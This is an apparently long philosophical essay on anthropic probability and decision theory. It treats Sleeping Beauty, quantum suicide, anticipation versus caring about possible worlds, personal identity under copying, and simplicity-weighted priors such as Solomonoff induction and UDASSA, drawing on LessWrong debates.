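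Carlsmith also thinks we don't need to change our beliefs to make better plans. In a case called Parfit's hitchhiker, a selfish driver finds you stranded in the desert and will save you only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 once you reach the city. Agents who follow ordinary causal or evidential decision theory would not pay once they arrived, so the driver leaves them to die. You can avoid this by being willing to pay even when you know you could get away with keeping the money, without having to convince yourself that something terrible would happen if you kept it. Carlsmith suggests that a Beauty who dislikes betting as if heads had a probability of 1/5 should likewise change how she bets and leave her credence alone.

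Some arguments for thirding don't involve bets. Carlsmith reports one by the philosopher Cian Dorr, in which the experimenters wake Beauty on both days whatever the coin shows, but if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, she hears a bell after about an hour. Before then, she should give each combination of day and result a credence of 1/4. If she hears no bell, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and ordinary conditioning leaves her with 1/3 for heads. She is then in nearly the same position as in the original problem, where she isn't woken on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Dorr's version adds that waking, but she now knows she isn't in it, so it would be surprising if adding it made the difference between 1/3 and 1/2.

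Earlier, we could tell Ruth's belief from Ben's by scoring their forecasts against the weather. With Beauty, even the scoring method is in dispute. Suppose we penalise her by the square of her error. Adding up the penalties from all her wakings favours a credence of 1/3 in heads, which has an expected penalty of about 0.33 per experiment, compared with about 0.38 for a credence of 1/2. Averaging the penalties within each experiment favours 1/2, which scores 0.25, compared with about 0.28 for 1/3. Armstrong takes such ambiguity, along with the failure of betting arguments to favour either side, as a sign that probability is the wrong tool here. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, since Dorr's argument doesn't depend on scoring. But anyone who says that Beauty's credence is a further fact should explain what would make it correct.

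### Quantum suicide

The difference between caring about a world and being able to affect it also matters in the quantum suicide argument. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. Suppose a gambler builds a machine that makes her rich if a quantum event with a weight of 0.01 occurs and kills her painlessly otherwise. She will never experience losing, so it may seem that she should expect to become rich and ignore the branches where she dies.

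In a LessWrong discussion of the idea, one participant said that he cared about all the future branches he could affect, but cared even more about the experiences he would actually have. The reply distinguished two senses of "care". The first applies to decisions that affect whether you die and what happens in the worlds where you do. You have to count those worlds because you are helping to determine what they contain. The second applies when you plan for the case in which you survive. You can leave out the worlds where you died, because nothing in that plan can affect them.

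Suppose the gambler assigns a utility of 50 to her ordinary life, 100 to being rich and 0 to a world where she has died. Using the machine has an expected utility of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, far less than 50. If she counts only the branches where she survives, using it appears to be worth 100. That calculation would be right for a survivor deciding how to spend the money, but the gambler has not yet used the machine, and her choice also affects the 99 per cent of branches where she would die.

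This reply works if she adds up value across branches. But if she values only the average quality of life in the branches where she is alive, much as Armstrong's average-valuing Beauty divides by the number of people who exist, using the machine would raise the score from 50 to 100. Pointing out what she controls would not change her mind, since she already knows that she would be causing the deaths and gives them no weight, so we would have to persuade her that the branches where she dies matter.

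The forum reply treats ignoring the worlds where you die as a way to save planning effort. Whether it is worth doing depends on how likely you are to survive, how much you would gain from more planning for survival, and how much from planning for all the possibilities. An hour spent planning for an outcome with a weight of 0.01 has to be very productive to justify the time. If the gambler survives, she can't affect the worlds where she died, and she can give all her attention to the situation she is in.

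## What anticipation is and what it tracks

The gambler could use simple arithmetic to work out how much time to spend planning for survival. People rarely do this. They have a feeling about what will happen to them next and prepare for it. Nesov's 2010 comment only hints at where this feeling comes from, but we can fill in the steps.

### The evolutionary account

1. Natural selection works through causes within a single world. An animal leaves more descendants if its movements have good physical effects on its own life and the lives of its relatives.
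2. Preparing for an event takes time and energy. Animals that prepared for likely events, where preparation helped, did better than animals that prepared for everything or for nothing.
3. In humans, a feeling of expecting one experience rather than another helps to direct this preparation.
4. As far as we know, none of our ancestors had an exact copy or met a reliable predictor, and none of them gained from what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. Selection therefore had no opportunity to attach the feeling to acausal control.
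5. We can still value what acausal control achieves, because we can value things that we don't expect to experience.

Paying Omega is an example of the last step, because you do it for the sake of a world you don't expect to experience.

Nesov's claim that anticipation concerns what we can control needs qualifying, because the farmer anticipates storms, which he cannot control. He controls only his response, so it would be more accurate to say that people anticipate events they could prepare for. Even this leaves out some cases, such as a patient in the dentist's chair who has nothing left to decide but still dreads the drill. A defender could reply that selection produces rough, general tendencies, and that dread was useful often enough to persist where it is useless. That may be true, but it makes the account hard to test, because the defender can call any anticipation without control a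 side effect.

Selection could also have favoured anticipation because it tracks a real feature of the world. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that a person's possible futures have an objective measure, and that creatures make better decisions when their expectations match it. His opponent agreed that expectations and the measure might match closely, but thought that an agent should choose by her own weights and treat the measure as a useful shortcut. We cannot settle this disagreement by looking at how anticipation evolved, since both views imply that evolved creatures would feel the same thing.

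### The comparison with hunger

Nesov compares anticipation with hunger. A doctor, for example, may be able to predict when a patient will next feel hungry, and explain why animals that felt hunger left more descendants. But the patient can't learn from this whether eating now would be good for him, let alone whether someone else needs the food more. He may crave cake after a large meal and have no appetite when he is ill and ought to eat. Similarly, we can feel anticipation and study it without learning what is worth bringing about.

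However, anticipation can be wrong in a way that hunger can't, as when you expect rain and the day stays dry. Anticipation is a forecast as well as a feeling, and an agent needs forecasts to work out what her actions will lead to. Nesov could accept this and still say that an accurate forecast doesn't settle what is good, but forecasts are harder to leave out of a theory of choice than hunger is.

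Anticipation is also pleasant or unpleasant in itself, which can make it less accurate. In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a defender of the caring reading explained wishful thinking by suggesting that part of his brain rewards him for expecting pleasant experiences, even when bad reasoning led him to expect them.

Some people may want to keep anticipation even if it turns out to be useless for making decisions, because they enjoy looking forward to things. One LessWrong contributor compared this to religious faith, which a person might keep for comfort while admitting it is irrational. Another replied that nobody has to decide to give up a confused idea, because it disappears once you understand the confusion. The comparison with hunger suggests that anticipation would persist, since understanding appetite doesn't stop people from getting hungry.

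### Thinking time and chocolate bars

Matolcsi used bets to analyse Sleeping Beauty's probabilities, and in *Probabilities are not the right concept* he treats anticipation the same way. For him, anticipating an event just means thinking about its consequences. The thinking is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't, so whether he anticipates the event depends on whether he wants to bet time on it. He is surprised when he loses such a bet, because he planned for one outcome and got another.

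This captures something about how people use anticipation, but people can also plan for things they don't expect. A family might spend an hour planning how to escape from a fire, although the chance of one this year is only 1 in 1,000, because the plan could save their lives. They might spend no time on tomorrow's rain, which is nearly certain, because there is nothing to plan. If the house does catch fire, they will be prepared but still astonished. We therefore can't infer the probability they assign to an event from planning time alone, just as we couldn't infer Ruth's or Ben's probability from the umbrella. A commenter under Matolcsi's post made a similar objection, that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is seem to be different ideas even where they give the same results.

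*Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, a 2010 LessWrong post, replaces anticipation with a trade. If you are about to be copied and wonder whether to expect to be a particular copy afterwards, the post recommends asking instead how many chocolate bars that copy would have to receive for you to give up one now. The idea came from an imagined case of two identical copies, one of whom is about to die. The author would give up a chocolate now so that the survivor could have two, but would not do the same for a stranger. The post concludes that anticipation is a special interest in certain future people and is part of the utility function.

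A generous person might also give up chocolate for a copy down the hallway out of kindness. The post suggests avoiding this by making the trade part of a competitive game, in which people want to win themselves. That may help, but a player who is unsure whether to regard the copy as himself won't know whether the copy's victory would count as his own.

A commenter under the post offered a definition closer to Matolcsi's. He would measure anticipation of an observation by the total weight of the worlds you could affect after making it. This would help you decide how much to plan for each observation. For the farmer, the measure is 0.38 for a falling barometer and 0.62 for a steady one. These are also the ordinary probabilities of the two readings, so in simple cases the definition agrees with the usual forecast, whether the weights express belief or concern.

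### The objection from observed frequencies

Coins come up heads about half the time, however we define anticipation. A commenter under Dai's post asked whether accepting the caring reading would mean denying that such regularities mean anything. Another commenter raised a similar problem under the chocolate post. If someone copies you repeatedly and shows different things to different copies, you will presumably see each thing with some frequency. That frequency seems to be a fact you discover rather than something your preferences could determine.

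One reply describes an experiment in which observed frequencies are a poor guide to choice. In each round, the experimenters start with one person, A, and make two copies of him, B and C. All three guess whether they are A before learning the answer. The experimenters then make another copy of each person and give it a cake if the person it came from guessed correctly. They then delete everyone except A and start again. After many rounds, the survivor remembers having been A every time. But a policy of guessing "not A" earns two cakes per round, compared with one for guessing "A".

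The commenter who had raised the problem thought that killing observers was cheating. He compared it to tossing a coin, killing the subject on heads and repeating the experiment on tails. A survivor would remember a long run of tails, even though he would have been right to expect heads and tails equally before each toss. The objection seems correct, because if we count everyone who learns his label in a round, including those who die, only a third learn that they are A, which fits the better bet. The experiment is therefore a reason not to rely on survivors' memories, but frequencies may still matter.

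Another participant accepted that different versions of you see every sequence of events that the laws of physics allow, including complete chaos. On this view, the versions that see regular patterns have much more weight, so you should expect to see them. He called this a "circular justification", because it explains our observations with a prior that already makes them probable.

The critic asked where the prior was. If it was in his head, how could a small brain have beliefs about every particle in the universe, and which part of it should he adjust to win the lottery? If it was outside his head, he suspected it was only "reality fluid" under another name. The reply was that the prior is a standard for what we should expect, roughly what a perfect reasoner would conclude from everything humans know and have observed. Nobody has fully defined this standard, just as nobody has fully defined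 morality, but adjusting your brain wouldn't change it, so a person's expectations can be mistaken. However, the perfect reasoner also has to start from some prior, and the critic could ask where that one is.

Frequencies can also arise without many worlds. *What a reduction of “probability” probably looks like* imagines a single world whose laws read symbols from a long tape. A simple rule generates the symbols, but nobody in that world has enough computing power to predict them. Coins there come up heads half the time, and the inhabitants find probability useful, even though the world has only one possible future. The post offers this as an alternative to Dai's degrees of caring. Dai replied that it explains why people use probability for results they can't compute, whereas he had asked why we think one kind of universe is more likely to exist than another, or more likely to be ours.

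### When a person divides

Expecting an event is different from expecting to have an experience. A father whose daughter has a dental appointment may expect her to be in pain and care about her pain more than he would about his own. He may also have as much control over it, since he can ask for an anaesthetic in either case. But he cannot anticipate feeling her pain, as he could if the appointment were his. Natural selection would have favoured parents who prepared for what happened to their children, so the evolutionary account needs to explain why we anticipate only some of the experiences we can influence.

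*An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (Kaj_Sotala, 2013) suggests a possible mechanism for anticipation. A commenter called Giles summarised it as a simple learner, which repeats whatever brings it rewards, with a planner attached. The planner has to label one object in its model of the world as "self", because otherwise the learner couldn't specify to the planner whose rewards to pursue. Another commenter pointed out that any agent with senses and limbs needs such a label, because it could know every physical fact about the world and still not know which body it controls. The label ordinarily fits only one body, but after copying it fits two.

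The philosopher Derek Parfit used a case like this to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. A person called Original divides like an amoeba into two people, Lefty and Righty, who both inherit his body and mind as people ordinarily inherit their own from one day to the next. On the standard view, neither is Original, since they are two people and he was one. Yet each has everything that makes ordinary survival worth caring about. Original therefore has reason to feel prudential concern, the special concern we have for our own futures, for both.

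Parfit also thought that we can anticipate only our own experiences. Weber explains in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern* that this creates a tension in Parfit's view. If prudential concern does not require identity but anticipation does, Original should care about Lefty's pain as he would about his own, but cannot anticipate it. Parfit considered a weaker notion, quasi-anticipation, which would not require identity. He doubted that it was coherent and feared that it would apply too widely, and he never resolved the problem.

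David Lewis held that identity does matter, despite the fission case. Douglas Ehring defended the extreme view that nothing matters in survival, so that no future person deserves this special concern. David Velleman agreed with Parfit that prudential concern doesn't require identity, and based it on anticipation instead. On his account, I anticipate an experience when I imagine it from the inside and my act of imagining leads causally to whoever has it. I don't have to specify whose experience it is. Because Original's act leads equally to Lefty and Righty, Velleman concluded that Original cannot anticipate the experiences of either.

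Weber thinks that Original can anticipate being Lefty or Righty, at least one at a time. Suppose Original knows that Lefty will wake in a red room and have a flu injection, while Righty will wake in a blue room and have none. If he imagines waking in a red room and feeling the needle, he is anticipating Lefty's experience, given what he believes about each of them. Weber proposes that to anticipate an experience is to imagine it from the inside, assume that it lies in one's future, and assume that it is phenomenally continuous with one's present experience. Two experiences are phenomenally continuous if they belong to one stream of consciousness, or would have if sleep had not interrupted it. Lefty and Righty both continue Original's stream, so he can anticipate being either.

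On this account, anticipation and prudential concern are closely related but separable. Someone blind from birth cannot imagine seeing, so she cannot anticipate what she will experience after an operation restores her sight, but she should still care about her future self in the usual way. A man who believes he is Joe Biden may anticipate Biden's flu injection. His concern is reasonable given his false belief, but he has no real reason to feel it, because his stream of consciousness will not lead to Biden's. Weber concludes that anticipation gives us reason for prudential concern when its assumption of continuity is true, and that we can have reason for such concern without anticipation.

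He also argues that concern follows the stream of consciousness rather than a person's memories and character. Most of us would dread torture even if a machine first erased our memories and character but kept us conscious throughout. We would not dread it in the same way if the victim were a Martian duplicate with all our memories. These judgements support Weber's account of how anticipation works, but they are weaker evidence about what we ought to care about. If selection shaped anticipation in a world where streams of consciousness never divided and nobody had a duplicate, we would probably make these judgements whether or not continuity matters.

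*The Anthropic Trilemma*, a post by Yudkowsky, asks how strongly you should anticipate each result when you are copied. If one copy will see red and the other green, it seems that you should expect each with 50 per cent probability. *The I-Less Eye*, by rwallace, argues that such numbers soon stop making sense. Suppose you live in a society where only the original person keeps their property, and you order 99 copies of yourself. If a machine makes them all at once, you seem to have a 1 per cent chance of finding that you are the original. If it makes them one after another, always from the original, you seem to have a 50 per cent chance at each step. The chance of still being the original at the end is then 0.5 to the power of 99, or less than one in a billion billion billion, even though both methods end with the same hundred people.

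A commenter argued that a third is a more natural figure than a quarter, because the person who has just left the machine for the second time may be any one of three people. rwallace objected to the question itself, arguing that anticipation works well in the situations for which it evolved, but that we should not expect a unique answer where it no longer applies, just as there may be no unique answer to whether a virus is alive.

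In *Relativity Theory for What the Future You Is and Isn't*, one participant wanted to know whether teleportation kills people in our universe. Another found it hard to say how a universe where it does would differ from one where it doesn't. If the two wouldn't differ, the only remaining question is how much to care about the person who steps out of the machine.

Anticipation can also lead to a bad choice. A commenter under rwallace's post imagines that someone will copy you and label the two copies A and B at random. A is then given a button. If she presses it, she will be tortured. If she doesn't, B will be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you would want A to press the button, since that means less torture and you have no reason to favour either copy. But A expects to feel the pain only if she presses it, so she probably won't.

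The commenter thinks A should press the button, because anything else would be inconsistent over time. As with counterfactual mugging, this assumes that her concern for the two copies should stay as it was. Another commenter explained why it doesn't stay the same. Much of what people want is to have certain experiences in their own future, and copies inherit this kind of desire, so each copy wants good experiences for herself. Copying therefore changes people's values as well as their number, which thought experiments about copying rarely mention.

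### Caring only about winning

If the weights on worlds express concern, it may seem that we could choose them to suit ourselves. The critic who proposed the wishful-thinking prior under Dai's post pointed out that everything goes well for him in infinitely many worlds, and asked why he should spend any effort on worlds that are hard to improve. In other worlds, people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin is covered in red body paint. His earlier answer was that people who expect a simple, orderly world mostly succeed. But that is true only if he lives in such a world, which he could no longer treat as a fact under the caring reading.

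In the other LessWrong discussion, a participant asked whether he could improve his prospects by starting to care about different futures. His opponent replied that you cannot change what you care about, because the changed preference would no longer be yours. That is a reason to refuse the change. Suppose a pill would make you care only about worlds where you win the lottery. Judged by your present concerns, the person who took it would waste your savings on tickets, and her approval wouldn't make that a good result.

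The reply was that people's preferences change all the time and they remain the same people. A powerful intelligence might gradually alter someone's brain, with no step larger than the changes he had already lived through, until he gave far more weight to versions of himself that won each day's lottery. The participant who described this said that if he expected it to happen to him, he would not expect his new preference to be a good guide to events, and would expect every draw to surprise him badly.

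If a ticket costs £1 and has a one in a million chance of winning £500,000, a normal player loses 50 pence per ticket on average. The altered player gives 99 per cent of his weight each day to worlds where he wins, so by his weighting a ticket gains him £494,999 on average. He learns nothing from losing, because he treats each draw as independent of earlier ones. After ten losses, the worlds he can still affect contain only 0.01 to the power of 10, or one part in a hundred billion billion, of his original concern. He keeps buying tickets for the sake of that small part.

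We can't tell from his weights alone how he will feel when he loses. If his anticipation has changed along with them, each loss will astonish him. If it hasn't, he will calmly expect to lose and buy the ticket anyway, because he cares more about the worlds where he wins. Nesov's distinction between anticipating and caring allows for either possibility. It also explains why wishing doesn't work, since caring more about a world doesn't make you more likely to observe it.

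This helps the caring reading but leaves the forecast unexplained. Before the change, the player could predict that he would lose nearly every day, and that prediction seems better than the one his new weights would support. A defender can say only that it is better according to the player's old weights, which most of us share. The critic will answer that it is better because the player really will lose. But if all possible worlds are real, he will win in some of them, so the critic needs either a single real world or an objective measure to support this.

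Changing the number of copies is no more effective. *The I-Less Eye* considers a plan to make a trillion copies of yourself if you win the lottery, wake them for ten seconds to enjoy it, and then merge them again. It argues that you would still win in only about one in several million branches of a quantum multiverse, even though you might expect before the draw to find yourself among the trillion winners. It also argues that asking for your chance of winning has no other clear meaning.

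### Whether the explanation is circular

A defender of the caring reading may appeal to evolution to explain why we do not have the lottery player's weights. One participant in the other LessWrong discussion did so, saying that we came to value worlds with our laws of physics because we evolved in such a world and cannot easily influence any other. But this explanation seems circular. In some possible worlds, creatures with absurd expectations are lucky every time, and in others the rules change as soon as any creature has adapted to them. We can dismiss these worlds as untypical only if we give them little weight. If those weights express only our concern, then evolution in an orderly world is typical because we care about orderly worlds, which is what the appeal to evolution was meant to explain.

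The rival account faces a similar charge. Its proponent argued that the great majority of evolved creatures would have expectations that match the objective measure, but he used the same measure to count them. The problem recurs with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of disorder, complete with false memories. The post *The I-Less Eye* argues that you are probably not one, because the vast majority of patterns that match you have an orderly history. A commenter replied that the opposite appears to be true, since a universe may spend unlimited time in disorder and produce such brains throughout. Neither writer can settle what is typical without deciding how to weight the cases.

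Part of the evolutionary account escapes this objection. Nesov referred to evolution working from the past of this one world, and that past is enough to explain why people here have a feeling of anticipation. We can look for evidence of it in fossils and other animals without comparing our world with any other. The argument becomes circular when we use the same history to show that orderly worlds deserve more weight, or that the feeling will stay accurate. A commenter on the post about the tape drew a similar limit, suggesting that the need for observers to survive might explain why we see the frequencies we do, given the other laws of physics, but not why those laws hold.

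The mainstream reading has a similar difficulty. Someone who thinks that only one world is real also relies on experience to show that experience is a good guide, which could not convince anyone who doubted it from the start. But on her view there is a fact about whether the real world will stay orderly, so her expectation can be right even if she can justify it only by circular reasoning. On the caring reading, if all possible worlds are real, creatures with exactly our past go on to see every possible future, so there is no single future for their expectations to be right about.

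## How much weight to give each possible world

Even if every possible future occurs, nobody can prepare for all of them equally. Most people who have tried to weight all possible worlds favour simple ones. A world is simple if a short computer program could produce its whole history. The standard version of this weighting is the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s as a theory of prediction and Dai used as an example.

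### Worlds as programs

Imagine a universal Turing machine that reads its program from a tape of 0s and 1s, and suppose we fill the tape by tossing a fair coin for each symbol, or bit. The chance that the tape begins with a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, and the chance that it begins with a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). Once the machine has read a complete program, it ignores the rest of the tape. The weight of a world w is the total chance of getting a program that produces it:

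P(w) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), summed over all programs p that produce w

The shortest program usually contributes much of this sum, so a world's weight is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of that program, called the world's Kolmogorov complexity. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 even if there are infinitely many worlds.

Each extra bit in a world's program halves its weight, so 20 extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a million. *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya 2014) gives the example of a world just like ours until tomorrow, when purple pumpkins fall from the sky. Its program must contain our laws of physics and also instructions for when and where the pumpkins appear. If those instructions take 40 bits, this world gets about a trillionth of the weight of the same world without the pumpkins. Someone who starts with these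 weights and conditions them on what she observes is using Solomonoff induction, and she doesn't expect the pumpkins to fall.

This weighting gives less weight to worlds with longer rules, but not to larger worlds. A short program can run every possible program by doing one step of the first, then one step each of the first two, and so on, so a multiverse of all computable worlds is simpler than most of the worlds in it. That doesn't make any single world easier to specify, because we would still have to say which program in the multiverse produces it, and this takes about as many bits as the program itself. One sceptic on LessWrong found the argument circular, because running all of a machine's programs will look simple if we measure simplicity by how easily that machine can run things.

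The length of a world's shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. To run programs written for machine V on machine U, we can put a translator in front of them. If the translator is 100 bits long, a world's shortest program on U is at most about 100 bits longer than its shortest program on V. But 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Evidence can overcome some of this. Suppose one theory starts with a 20-bit advantage on our machine but gives each result a probability of only 1/2, while a rival theory predicts every result with certainty. After 20 observations they have equal weight, and after 30 the rival is ahead by about a thousand to one. The pumpkin world is harder to deal with, because it agrees with the orderly world about everything up to now. If someone designs a machine on which the instruction for pumpkins is a single bit, no observation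 before tomorrow will correct the weight that machine gives the pumpkin world.

### Simplicity as an objective measure

On one reading, simplicity weights belong to reality and we try to discover them. *PSA*, a 2026 LessWrong post about this debate, attributes the view to the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Tegmark's mathematical multiverse hypothesis holds that every mathematical structure exists and that our world is one of them. If simple structures have more of the objective measure, that would explain why we find ourselves in an orderly world. But then something in reality has to determine which machine measures simplicity, and it is hard to see what could single out one of two machines whose weights differ by a factor of 10^30.

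Weights on whole worlds also don't tell an observer which person in a world to expect to be. Dai proposed an extension called UDASSA on a mailing list in the late 1990s, though he has since rejected it. The name stands for the universal distribution plus the "absolute self-selection assumption". UDASSA gives weights to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience:

weight of an observer-moment ≈ 2^(−(A + B))

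Here A is the number of bits needed to produce the world, and B is the number needed to find the observer-moment within it. Suppose one world contains a single observer, and another, equally simple, contains 1,024 copies of her. If it takes 10 more bits to specify one of the copies, each copy gets 1/1,024 of the single observer's weight, and all the copies together get the same weight as the single observer. UDASSA can also handle an infinite universe, since most places in it have very long addresses, so the weights add up to a finite total.

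However, the results depend on how a program locates an observer. In Sleeping Beauty, suppose the heads and tails worlds are equally simple. If the program locates a waking by its date, "Monday" and "Tuesday" could take the same number of bits. All three wakings then have equal weight, and Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3. If the program locates a waking by counting, it needs one extra bit on tails to specify which of the two wakings it picks out. Each waking on tails then has half the weight of the waking on heads, so her credence is 1/2. The answer depends on which method is shorter on the reference machine, and we have no practical way to find out. The shortest program may not have separate parts for describing the world and locating the observer.

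UDASSA also gives more weight to people who are easier to find. A person standing beside the largest object in the galaxy has a shorter address than an identical person in an ordinary place. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi discusses a race in which civilisations build ever bigger obelisks to make their own lives count for more. It would be as odd to care more about someone because of an obelisk as to think the obelisk made her more real, so this problem also affects people who use UDASSA's weights to measure concern.

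### Simplicity as concern

In a 2014 dialogue, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the geometric picture of probability and desirability described earlier, set out the view that giving simpler worlds more weight expresses caring more about them. He believed in a mathematical multiverse at least as large as Tegmark's, but thought that no part of it exists more, or is more likely, than any other.

In the dialogue, A tells B about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. A pretends that a certain starting pattern eventually produces intelligent creatures, and that one of them has worked out how to build a device that would destroy their universe. B hopes that the others will stop him. A then says that nobody will ever learn the result, and later that the simulation has been cancelled. B still hopes the creatures survive. The rule and the starting pattern determine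 what happens to them, whether or not anyone runs the simulation.

B's hope weakens only when A says the rule is actually complicated and takes millions of bits to describe. B thinks it is more beautiful and more important for good lives to arise from simple beginnings, and calls this a personal preference.

A objects that without a concept of existence, B can't use Solomonoff induction to say how likely different worlds are. B answers that he doesn't need to. What a believer in Solomonoff induction calls a world's probability, B calls his concern for it. If both use simplicity weights, they calculate the same sum:

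Σ 2^(−K(w)) × U(w, a)

So B always chooses the same action as the believer. He doesn't know whether our world is simpler than the Game of Life world, but he can change ours much more easily, so most of his decisions are about our world.

A suspects that something is missing, because B doesn't seem to anticipate seeing simple things. B replies that he prepares for simple things, since he cares more about what he does in those cases, and asks how that differs from anticipating them. His reply brings together the anticipation and concern that Nesov separated in 2010. But the family who planned for a fire prepared for something they did not expect, so anticipation involves more than preparing.

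A also asks why our world looks simple if simple worlds don't exist any more than complicated ones, which seems very unlikely to A. B asks what measure A is using to call it unlikely. B's reply is consistent, but it gives up the explanation of order that an objective measure was supposed to provide. One commenter said that if he became convinced that all possibilities existed equally, he would change what he cared about, so for him the view would change ordinary life.

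Other commenters thought B's preference was unfair. One argued that it makes sense to like simple physics, but not to care less about people because they run on uglier physics. Dai suggested answering this charge by dividing concern equally between tapes that start with 0 and tapes that start with 1, then dividing each half equally according to the second bit, and so on. Of all 23-bit tapes, 2^20 begin with any given 3-bit program, but only one contains any given 23-bit program. Someone who cares equally about every tape will therefore care roughly a million times as much about the world with the 3-bit program as about the world with the 23-bit program.

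Garrabrant gave much the same defence, saying that his weights were uniform over infinite tapes and that no fact about infinite groups of worlds could show that he was neglecting the larger group. Whole numbers illustrate his point. We can assign ten odd numbers to every even number, using each odd number exactly once, or assign ten even numbers to every odd number in the same way. Either group can therefore be made to look ten times as large as the other. We have to choose a way of measuring the groups before we can say which is larger.

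This answers the charge of unfairness, but it also means Garrabrant's way of treating things equally is only one of many. He treats tapes equally, and as another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out, the result still depends on the language we write the programs in.

It is also unclear how anyone would have come to care about simplicity in this way. One commenter argued that evolution adapts bacteria to their actual environment, not to a mixture of all possible environments. Even if evolution began with a simplicity prior, there would be no reason for it to produce minds that discard all the information accumulated since and start from that prior again. Garrabrant answered that his concern for worlds without him in them doesn't affect his decisions, so it doesn't reduce his evolutionary fitness. That explains why selection might not remove such a concern, but not how he acquired it.

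### How steeply concern should fall

B still hopes that the creatures with the complicated rule survive, "but not nearly as much". If he strictly weighted worlds by simplicity, even one million extra bits in the rule's description would divide his concern by a number with more than 300,000 digits, and he would care almost nothing about whether they survived. Benya agreed with Garrabrant that a multiverse without a measure was the most reasonable hypothesis, and also cared more about simple worlds, but not that much more.

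Benya first pointed out that even if physicists found simple laws that fitted every experiment, we couldn't be sure that those laws alone had produced us. Suppose someone intervened in the Earth's history so that orchids never evolved, but left the laws of physics alone. The people there would run the same experiments, find the same laws, and assume that those laws alone had produced them. But a computer that ran the laws without the intervention would produce our world, with orchids. There are so many ways to interfere with a simple world that, if all the resulting worlds are equally real, we probably live in one of them. Someone who cares mainly about simple worlds should still act as if she lived in one, because people in the simple world reason as she does, and she wants them to act well.

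Nesov replied to Benya that an agent can reason only with its map of its surroundings. It will act the same way in every world where it has the same map, so he saw no use in distinguishing between those worlds. But the same act can have good results in one of them and bad results in another, so the agent still needs weights to decide which act is best. Nesov would put those weights on events in the map.

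To test how steeply concern should fall as worlds become less simple, Benya imagined that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. If every possible experience occurs, some people with our past will hear this. You could act as though only some possible things exist, in case that is true, and change your approach only after the announcement or some equally disorderly event. With strict simplicity weights, this plan looks silly because the worlds with the announcement hardly matter. Benya thought the plan was rather good, which suggested that a world with one strange event matters nearly as much as a perfectly orderly one.

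Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that there is no measure, and that acting on the right view is worth 1, whichever view is right. Let s be the share of your concern that goes to worlds where nothing disorderly ever happens, if there is no measure. Waiting then loses 0.9s and gains 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if s is less than 1/9. With strict simplicity weights, s is close to 1 and waiting is not worthwhile. But if acting on the right view were worth ten times as much in the case where existence is real, waiting would gain 1 and lose at most 0.9, so it would be a good plan even with strict weights. Benya did think this difference would be very important, so liking the plan doesn't show that concern falls gently.

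In a reply to Benya's post, Dai questioned whether we should use simplicity weights at all. He thought the original case for Solomonoff induction was that the universal prior is not too different from the right prior, whatever that is, provided the right prior belongs to a broad class such as the computable ones. After enough observations, the two priors' predictions converge. He suggested something similar about concern. A human brain contains a finite amount of information, so nobody can distribute concern too differently from some universal prior. An agent that used the universal prior would look fairly reasonable to us, even though it had the wrong values.

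Dai's "not too different" allows very large differences. If a k-bit program can compute your weights, the universal prior gives each world at least about 2^(−k) times the weight you give it. For k = 1,000, the prior's weight could be about 10^301 times smaller than yours. The limit also works in only one direction, because the universal prior can give a lot of weight to worlds that you ignore completely. Someone who cared only about worlds with dragons could describe her concern in a sentence or two, so she would fall within Dai's limit, but she would disagree with Garrabrant about nearly every world. Dai was wary of saying that we do or should care more about simple worlds. He thought the universal prior might be a distraction, and that we first need to understand what it means for people to have certain values.

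### Values chosen to fit the theory

Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had tried to believe in a multiverse without a measure. He gave up because he thought that if you may choose your values freely, you can make any theory agree with ordinary behaviour, and he now put this objection to Garrabrant. Suppose someone believes that every physically possible thing happens somewhere, and insists that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. He could say that infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that he gives those copies more weight. Kokotajlo asked whether this differed in principle from what Garrabrant was doing.

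Kokotajlo also doubted that Garrabrant really valued simplicity. Garrabrant had probably thought that all worlds mattered equally before he learned of the problem. If someone proved that an objective measure existed and favoured simple worlds, Kokotajlo expected Garrabrant to be delighted and go back to valuing all worlds equally. That would suggest that Garrabrant had adopted his preference for simple worlds only to rescue his theory.

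Garrabrant answered that each world has one weight, which may be subjective or objective. If he learned of an objective measure, he would use it in place of his own weights, so he would not count simplicity twice. He compared this to someone who follows a moral code she thinks is subjective, then learns that it is objectively correct. She would keep following it, though she might expect more people to follow it too. Garrabrant's position can be consistent, but if he would drop his weights as soon as he found an objective measure, they seem to be more a substitute for a missing fact than something he values for itself.

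Garrabrant conceded that he saw no objective difference in the teapot case. He held that simple things really are more important from his own point of view, and would remain so even if he changed his mind, just as killing would still be bad if he came to approve of it. Kokotajlo thought this counted against the theory, because a theory gets little credit for fitting ordinary life if the same move can make almost any set of beliefs fit it.

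That seems right. Someone who merely cares more about worlds with teapots has made no prediction, so astronomers cannot prove him wrong by searching and finding nothing. A defender of the caring reading might answer that we could also invent an objective measure that favours those worlds, but someone who believed in that measure would expect to find the teapot, and the failed search would prove him wrong.

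Kokotajlo made the same point about disagreements between people who all favour simplicity. Suppose physicists are planning a particle collider experiment. Half of society uses a simplicity prior that gives result A a 99 per cent probability, and the other half uses one that gives result B a 99 per cent probability. If the weights are beliefs and the result is A, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the first prior. But if the weights express concern, the two groups disagree about ethics. After A occurs, the second group can say that they hadn't predicted anything, and that they must live in a more complicated world than they hoped. Kokotajlo thought the experiment would not influence this dispute at all.

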